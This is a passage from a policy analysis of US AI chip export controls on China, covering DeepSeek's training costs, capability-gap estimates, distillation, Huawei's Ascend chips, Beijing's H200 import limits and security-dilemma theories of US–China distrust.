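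Those omissions are large. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he was not certain of them. If they are right, the V3 run used about 4% of the company's chips, and its $5.6 million cost was about half a percent of their price. People who compared that cost with the billions that American companies spend were comparing one training run with whole company budgets. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better comparison, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper.

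### Who gains from a cheaper method

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in his January 2025 essay, a response to the panic over R1, that V3 cost roughly what one should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judges V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount worth about a factor of two in cost. Since V3 came about a year after those models, it should have cost about an eighth as much.

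By that standard, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, which it probably did. The factor of two is the weak point, because it is Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's product. Without it, the threshold falls to about $22 million, and V3 may well have been cheaper than the trend predicted. Epoch AI rates the March 2025 update of V3 slightly above both 2024 versions of Sonnet, which suggests that the original V3 wasn't far behind them, though the update had three more months of work.

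His second argument is that companies use more efficient methods to build better models rather than to buy fewer chips, so a company with more chips can do more with the same discovery. If a new method makes each unit of compute twice as useful, a lab with 100 units gains the equivalent of 100 more, while a lab with 10 units gains the equivalent of 10.

| | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Ratio | Difference |
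|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| Only the smaller lab has it | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | 80 |
| Both labs have it | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 | 180 |

A smaller lab can use a more efficient method to reduce its relative disadvantage only while it keeps the method secret. DeepSeek published V3's methods, so American companies could copy whatever they hadn't already discovered.

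But a larger difference in compute does not necessarily mean a larger difference in ability. In Amodei's example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so doubling spending adds about 6. On this curve, an efficient method equivalent to doubling both labs' spending would raise the larger lab from 60% to 66% and the smaller from 40% to 46%, leaving the gap in ability unchanged.

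The smaller lab's absolute level also matters for safety. If a model becomes dangerous at 50%, one more doubling would take the smaller lab past that point without narrowing the larger lab's lead. Efficient methods therefore spread dangerous capabilities to developers with fewer chips, even if those developers never catch up.

Amodei also denies that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek innovated. He guessed that the leading American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek at the time, and he expected the gap to widen greatly with the next generation of data centres. If his guess is right, V3 is weak evidence for either side, because the shortage had barely begun.

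Models from 2026 are a better test, and they suggest that Chinese efficiency is real but not extraordinary. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for any one request. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports the company's claim that the new design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is less than the fourfold yearly gain Amodei considers normal, although Moonshot's figure may not include every improvement.

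The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its price ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a company can sell at a loss. Still, if scarcity had forced Chinese companies to become far more efficient, one would expect a larger and more consistent price difference.

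### Whether inventing better methods takes chips

A shortage of chips might also slow the search for efficient methods, but Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. The paper collects 36 improvements in training methods that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimates how much compute developing each one took. About half would have been possible on only eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2.

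Chinese companies have far more than eight H100s, so this evidence suggests they can still develop many improvements under the controls. But the count gives every improvement equal weight, and the other half needed more compute. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

Chip scarcity can also limit how much companies gain from the methods they invent. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Better methods have multiplied efficiency by tens of thousands for frontier developers, but by much less for those who stayed small. Such improvements are also hard to discover with few chips because they may look unimpressive in small tests. The paper suggests that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could therefore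 slow algorithmic progress substantially.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version of this idea, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of a lab's methods, but a lab can't use methods whose quality exceeds its compute. Suppose the same two labs have 100 and 10 units of compute, and the quality of methods rises from 5 to 20. The larger lab's capability quadruples, from 500 to 2,000. The smaller lab can use methods only up to a quality of 10, so its capability doubles, from 50 to 100. In this version, unlike on Amodei's curve, the lab with more chips pulls ahead.

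The same paper offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have invented methods that suit large runs because their employers were building ever larger data centres. Researchers with fewer chips might look for, and find, methods that suit small runs. This is a more careful version of the critics' theory of scarcity, and nobody has tested it properly. GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released in November 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), may be an example. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

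V3's savings matter less today because leading companies now use their chips differently. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the first, general stage of training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Later training, which teaches skills such as reasoning, rose from 5% to 55% over the same period. DeepSeek's savings on V3 were almost entirely in the first stage. Qian adds that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit people who work in the United States. Salaries of about an eighth of the American level probably add to the difficulty.

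### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Chinese executives have good reasons to be careful when discussing chip shortages, because complaining can worry investors and suggest that the American policy works. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unusually direct in July 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Zhipu's founder was more optimistic in June 2026. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that he told Elon Musk a Chinese company would match Anthropic's top model before the end of the year.

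Privately, people who know the companies' operations describe more trouble. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new limits on remote access could delay it into 2027.

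Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because it can't find enough in China to make up the loss. One person with knowledge of the company expects Kimi K4 around mid-2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

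These forecasts come from people who may want the rule softened, and the rule had been in force for only days. Still, the forecasts are consistent with Liang's remark. If scarcity mainly made these companies more efficient, losing rented chips should barely slow them down, but they expect it to delay them by months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the capability gap by finding when an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies made every leading model in that period.

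For its overall measure, CAISI estimates each model's ability and each test question's difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the difference between the two. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

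DeepSeek's own tests put the same model only about two months behind. On familiar public tests, V4 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5, scoring 90% against 96% on a set of hard science questions. The gap was much wider on tests that CAISI had kept private or that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 scored 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so it isn't a neutral judge. But it committed to its tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick ones that favour American models.

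Other organisations estimated similar or slightly smaller gaps in the following months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, which put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, which anyone can download, and most of the best Chinese models are open. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security.

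| Published in 2026 | Source | Chinese or open model | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, overall | about 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July | British institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | leading open models | closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
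| November | Barry | GLM-5.3 | closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| December | 80,000 Hours | best Chinese models | American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The 3% gap in Mint's headline comes from one test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best entry scored 83.4. A few points can represent many months of progress when both models are near the top of a test.

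The gap probably widened in the autumn. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so part of the change may come from the new method. The gap also widens when an American company releases a new model and shrinks when a Chinese company does, so a single month's figure can mislead.

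All these gaps are small for such a large difference in compute. If methods become four times as efficient each year and everyone's compute stays constant, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute should be two years behind, since 4 × 4 = 16. If compute also quadruples each year, the lag should be one year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute of GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking appeared in November 2025, about seven months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a similar score.

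Chinese companies are therefore doing better than one would expect from China's total chip supply. Efficient methods may be one reason. National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual projects, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several rival laboratories. Chinese developers may also have saved compute by learning from American models.

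### How distillation blurs the evidence

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. It is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used answers from one of its own R1-type models to teach V3 to reason. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, which it attributes to design changes.

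Distillation can replace some of the compute that a developer lacks. To teach a model to reason from scratch, a company must let it attempt each problem many times to find good answers. Copying good answers from a stronger model lets the company skip much of that work, which the stronger model's owner has already done. If each exchange in Anthropic's figure contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 400 billion tokens. That is under 3% of the text V3 learned from in its main training, but it would be a very large supply of examples for the later stages, where leading companies now use most of their compute.

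It is hard to tell from a model's results how much its developer relied on distillation. Kimi K3 took first place on a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release, but it scored only 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, against 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation, since a distilled model might copy the kinds of answers it has seen and do worse on unfamiliar problems. But CAISI warns that its overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on that one test. CAISI also found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose developer is also accused of distillation. That model was about four months behind in cyber ability and six months behind overall.

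Both sides can use distillation to explain away evidence against them. If critics say the small gap proves that the controls have failed, defenders can answer that it would be larger if Chinese companies weren't copying American models. That is probably true, but distillation also shows that chip controls can't secure a long lead by themselves, because a company can distil a model over an ordinary internet connection.

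The events of autumn 2026 won't settle the argument either, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as BIS restricted remote access. According to The Business Times, those defences had already helped delay GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot. If the gap grows in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which measure caused it.

Distillation also complicates the defenders' hope that a lead would give American companies time to slow down for safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that the present gap may be a poor measure of that time. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they derive from the United States, including distilled answers and smuggled chips. If American companies released stronger models more slowly,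 Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. A lead measured at six or seven months could then last longer, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models.

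## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Chinese companies would need far fewer smuggled and rented chips if factories in China could supply them. China is building its own AI chips, and the export controls have probably sped up parts of that work and slowed others. Critics often argue that the controls made China build chips faster and that it will therefore catch up, but there is little sign so far that Chinese chips will soon match the best foreign ones.

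### China's plans before 2022

China set out to build a chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. The government launched a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and published Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing, the next year. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding for the drive at about $150 billion. The target was for domestic factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, uses this history to argue against the claim that the controls only encourage China to build its own industry.

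American pressure also began before 2022. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology, including chips. Huawei came back in 2023 with a phone whose processor SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had made on a 7-nanometre process, as Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) recounts. (A lower number of nanometres means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.)

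The state fund's growth gives a rough measure of the controls' effect. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in a second round in 2019, and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in a third in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Another 47% increase would still have brought the third round to about 300 billion yuan. By this measure, the 2022 controls added something to funding that was already growing quickly, although the 2019 round may itself have been partly a response to the action against Huawei.

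### Customers for Chinese chips

Public money didn't give Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei struggled for years to win large orders from Chinese technology companies, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. A company that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to choose slower ones and rewrite its software for them. The controls changed this, CSIS explains, because Chinese companies now had to plan for losing access to foreign chips altogether.

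Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Although this helps the chipmakers, Li expects the controls to slow the Chinese AI companies that use the chips.

Besides revenue, large orders give a factory practice in finding faults and give customers a reason to improve the software. Huawei finally got such orders in April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about buying more. Mediafax's Romanian account of a Reuters report says that Huawei planned to deliver about 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, during the year.

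Beijing's own rules have also created demand for Chinese chip equipment. Companies that build chip factories in China must now show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and the long-term goal is 100%, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. The article credits the rule with 30% revenue growth in the first half of 2025 at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment. But American limits on foreign equipment would have sent customers to Naura even without the rule.

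The controls therefore both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers. Bans on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but bans on equipment and memory limit how many chips it can make. A policy that banned only finished chips would probably help Huawei most. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* also finds mixed results: the restrictions have cut Chinese factories off from essential equipment, but China has responded by investing more, and American firms have lost market share.

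### What happened after the US blacklisted companies

The most careful statistical evidence concerns blacklists of individual companies, not the chip rules of 2022. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied what happened when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or two similar lists. They used a database of supply relationships to identify American companies that sold to each listed organisation, and compared them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after, and took the difference between the groups' changes as the effect of the listing.

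The American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their share prices dropped 2.5% further than standard market models predicted, an average loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion across all 156. They also cut ties with Chinese customers who weren't on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

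Critics worry that such losses leave American chip companies less to spend on new technology. The study found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment but not most research. Nvidia, at least, isn't short of money. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that licensed sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, when its profit doubled from a year earlier.

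Blacklisting pushed the listed Chinese companies to sign up new Chinese suppliers as they lost American ones. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, so the Chinese share rose. Revenue also increased at foreign companies that the American rules didn't reach, especially in countries allied with the United States, which suggests that the listed companies bought more from them too. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more machines from ASML until the Dutch government also restricted those sales.

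These results don't transfer directly to AI chips. The data end in 2023 and cover many industries, and the study counts suppliers without measuring how good their products are. A telecoms company may easily find a Chinese replacement for an American cable maker, but no Chinese company could replace ASML's best machines. BIS also tends to list companies that Beijing favours, which might have switched to Chinese suppliers anyway, though this is less of a concern because the study found no sign of switching before the listings.

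Patent studies are less clear. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies that the United States restricted with unrestricted ones, before and after the restrictions. American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, and no other group of applicants there showed a significant fall. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that losing American customers gave them less reason to innovate, the opposite of what the critics predict.

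Crosignani and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), who found that controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. The two findings are compatible, since a company might file fewer patents abroad while working harder to replace imports. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines a longer trend by linking all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to the scientific papers that share their key phrases. This method can show whose science Chinese inventors draw on, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls.

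### Lithography, yield and memory

Whether China catches up depends on a few manufacturing steps that are very hard to copy. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon disc, and shorter wavelengths print finer detail. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chinese factories can't buy them, so they use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light.

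A factory can still make fine patterns with DUV light by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another on the same layer. SMIC's 7-nanometre process works this way. But each additional pass takes time on a scarce machine and must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. As a result, the factory makes fewer chips, and a larger share of them are faulty.

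The share of chips that work is called the yield, and it falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects are scattered at random, the share of chips without any is e^(−area × defect density). If a factory leaves 0.1 serious defects per square centimetre, about 90% of its 1-square-centimetre phone processors will work, but only 45% of its 8-square-centimetre AI chips. If more printing steps raise the defects to 0.3 per square centimetre, the phone yield falls to 74% and the AI yield to 9%. Real yields are better than this because manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. The difference in yield still helps explain how Huawei could return to making phones in 2023 and remain short of AI chips three years later.

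High-bandwidth memory has a similar problem. Manufacturers stack a dozen or so thin memory chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, a 12-layer stack works 89% of the time. At 95% per layer, it works 54% of the time. Chinese factories started years behind the South Korean ones, and the shortage of this memory currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else.

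Huawei hopes to work around the lithography problem by stacking the processor's own circuits in layers, a design it calls LogicFolding. According to Brookings, Huawei claims that such chips will match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to begin production on that process in 2028, so Huawei would still be about three years behind if both companies kept to schedule.

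Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, argues that Chinese factories can't challenge American computing power without EUV machines, and that this would be even more certain if the United States and its allies also restricted DUV machines and their maintenance. But Paul Triolo, the consultant, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers could begin to meet demand from 2027, because their suppliers have had four years to develop substitutes for the banned tools. Both could be right, since China might make enough chips for most everyday uses and still fall further behind at the frontier.

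### DeepSeek's traffic on Huawei chips

Software also long deterred AI developers from using Huawei's chips. Most write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning a lot of code. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The system was already handling large amounts of real traffic, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* ("DeepSeek publishes inference data for Huawei chips").

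DeepSeek's figures show that Huawei has made progress but still trails. The Ascend system took a median of 277 milliseconds to begin a reply, compared with 205 for an unnamed competitor. Each Huawei chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, or 37% of what the competitor's chip earned. DeepSeek didn't publish its costs, so the Huawei chip might still be the better buy if it's cheap enough.

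TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200, and reports that the 950DT has about 17% of its peak calculating speed but half its memory speed. Writing replies depends mostly on memory speed, so the slower processor matters less, and the 950DT manages about 30% of the GB200's output at this task. Better software and a change in how DeepSeek spreads the model across chips had raised the 950DT's speed 2.75-fold.

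Training depends much more on computing speed, where the 950DT is weak. It performs about 1,034 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 8,300, roughly half that of the H100 from 2022. DeepSeek's results are good evidence that Chinese chips can run Chinese models for the public, but little evidence on whether a Chinese company could train its next leading model without American chips.

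### Why Beijing limits purchases of the H200

Washington's decision to allow H200 sales tested how Beijing would respond when Chinese companies could legally buy better chips. By January 2026 the companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* reports that Chinese officials then summoned the companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Officials also told customs officers not to let the chips in.

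Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in the summer, planning to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. But most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

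Beijing's import policy is expensive for Chinese AI companies. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* adds that an eight-chip H200 server now cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

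Brookings thinks Beijing no longer trusts American chip companies as suppliers, and the history of the H20 supports this. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s while Washington allowed the sales. After Washington's reversals over the chip in 2025, Chinese officials cited security and told companies not to buy it. An AI company that built its systems around the H200 could lose its supply just as suddenly.

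Beijing may also be willing to accept weaker AI for a while to protect its chipmakers. Brookings compares this to how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese network, UnionPay, improved. Beijing may also be bargaining. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, quoted by Asia Financial, said that it was trying to find out what larger concessions it could win on American technology controls.

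### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that selling chips to China discourages its own chipmakers. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips, Huawei may lose an order, and the buyer's programmers keep working in CUDA. Triolo, quoted by Brookings, thinks large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips. Beijing's decision to hold 600,000 chips at the border suggests that officials there share this concern, which gives Sacks's argument some support.

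But the argument works only if Beijing lets companies choose which chips to buy. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a strategy of using American chips while building a domestic industry. The summer's approvals fit that strategy, because officials wanted companies to train models on H200s and to prefer Chinese chips for running them. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so an H200 sold on those terms helps Chinese AI and does Huawei little harm. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* notes that DeepSeek's new software runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for companies to use both.

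The same evidence also complicates the case against the controls. If Beijing pursues self-reliance even when Washington offers to sell, the present controls can't be its only reason. Earlier controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, but in that case relaxing the controls now won't restore its confidence. The 2026 experience doesn't show what China would have done if Washington had never restricted chips.

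### How the time horizon changes the verdict

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the value of the controls depends on when AI will have its main effect on national power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he says that if this takes a decade or more, the early delay to China matters less and the long-term harms matter more. China would have an independent chip industry and supply chains that future controls can't reach, and Washington would have lost both a threat and something to offer in negotiations.

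How well the controls appear to work can depend on when their effect is measured. Suppose that China would have 100 units of compute without the controls, growing by 50% a year. The controls cut this to 60 units but raise growth to 60% a year by stimulating the domestic industry. After two years China has 154 units instead of 225, so the controls look very successful. After about eight years it has as much as it would have had without them, and from then on it has more. If the controls raise growth to 70%, China catches up to that level after about four years. If the equipment bans slow growth instead, it never does. Nobody has measured the effect on growth well enough to say which case is closest to the truth.

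Ding favours the long view because earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also points out that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic, in its 2026 paper, expects it by 2028.

Anthropic argues, in effect, that a strong Chinese chip industry in the mid-2030s would arrive too late to matter. It says that a country could put a new military capability into use within weeks, and that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, so an early lead in compute will grow. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes the loopholes now. Anthropic would benefit from such a policy, but one admirer of Ding's book also objects that Ding's essay gives too little weight to very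 rapid progress.

For safety, the shorter horizon seems more relevant. Ding's examples concern how long an economy or an army takes to reorganise around a technology, but some dangers don't depend on such reorganisation. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A criminal with a similar model could look for flaws to exploit before the rest of the economy adopts AI. Ding answers that the same work showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected, and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

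However, limits on equipment work slowly, so people who expect decisive AI by 2028 should care mainly about controls on finished chips, memory and remote access. Equipment limits matter most over the longer period Ding has in mind, when the outcome will depend largely on whether companies such as Naura can replace the machines that China can't buy.

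## How chip controls create distrust, and what else does

Even if chip controls fail to slow Chinese AI, they could do diplomatic harm by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States would take advantage of an agreement on AI safety. Critics of the controls usually call this effect distrust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations, defines mistrust narrowly as a belief that the other side "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". A Chinese official who distrusts Washington in this sense might expect it to use reports from AI inspectors to choose targets for new sanctions.

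Anger and conflicts of interest are both different from distrust. A Chinese official can be furious about the chip rules and still expect Washington to keep a promise about incident warnings. Beijing also has a reason to refuse an agreement that would freeze China in second place, even if it is sure that the Americans would comply. Inspections and gradual steps can reduce the risk of being cheated, but they can't make an agreement attractive to a country if its terms are bad for that country.

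### The security dilemma

Two governments can fail to cooperate even when both want the same outcome. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave may do better to leave first.

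Suppose that an agreement is worth 4 to each of two countries if both keep it and 2 if both break it. A country that breaks it alone gets 3, and one that keeps it alone gets 1. If a country thinks the other will comply with probability p, keeping the agreement is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Keeping it is better if p is above one half. Now suppose that being cheated is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1. Keeping the agreement is then better only if p is above seven eighths. The country needs much more trust before it will cooperate, even though it is no more suspicious than before. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

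In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's trade and colonies. Chip controls fit this pattern. American officials want them to keep advanced AI away from the Chinese army, but they also limit civilian companies and leave China more exposed if AI gives the United States a military advantage.

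Defenders of the controls hope that a large lead would let the United States take more risks for safety, and Jervis's analysis partly supports them. A country that can withstand being cheated needs less trust, because it can wait to see what the other does. But he warns that if a country gains this security by becoming much more powerful than the others, they grow apprehensive and cooperation becomes less likely. A bigger lead could lower America's threshold from seven eighths towards one half while raising China's.

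Jervis also distinguishes rivalries that pressure worsens from rivalries that pressure restrains. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) illustrates the two models with historical cases. In the spiral model, both sides would accept things as they are, but each mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression, so threats make the rivalry worse. Germany built up its navy to deter Britain before the First World War, and Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France. In the deterrence model, one side really wants to overturn the existing order, so threats help restrain it and concessions encourage it, as at Munich in 1938. A government often can't tell which kind of rivalry it is in.

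The chip dispute offers some support for both the deterrence model and the spiral model. When Washington relaxed its H200 policy, Beijing kept most of the chips out and may have been looking for larger concessions, which fits the deterrence model. The spiral model fits Beijing's response to the wider blacklist Washington introduced in September 2025, which was to impose new restrictions of its own within two weeks.

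Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but can't both have it. For example, if each country feels secure only when its army is the larger one, reassurance is useless. AI may create the same dilemma. If leaders in both capitals believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability will dominate the other, each needs to be ahead, and lifting the chip controls wouldn't remove the reason for the rivalry.

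### The controls as containment

Xi Jinping has objected to the controls in almost the same terms for years. In November 2023 he told President Biden that suppressing Chinese technology would "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development", according to ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*. At their meeting in Lima a year later, he criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account of that meeting, in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes a warning against using national security as a "pretext" to contain other countries.

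The complaint also appears in Chinese arms control policy. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office called for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" in the same passage that set out the government's position on military AI. Beijing therefore seems to consider access to technology part of the discussion about military AI, so American negotiators who want to discuss only safety are asking it to set aside an issue it considers relevant.

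Official statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A government that wants chips will call the controls unjust whatever it privately thinks. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* also raises the possibility that leaders encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to strengthen their position at home. Actions that hurt a government's own interests, such as Beijing's refusal to let in hundreds of thousands of H200 chips, are better evidence. But distrust of the US as a chip supplier doesn't necessarily extend to a safety agreement.

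### Safety as a cover story

According to *MAD problem*, an article on US–China AI diplomacy, some people in China suspect that American AI companies talk about safety to control how the technology develops, and that requests for safety data are a trick to get Chinese secrets.

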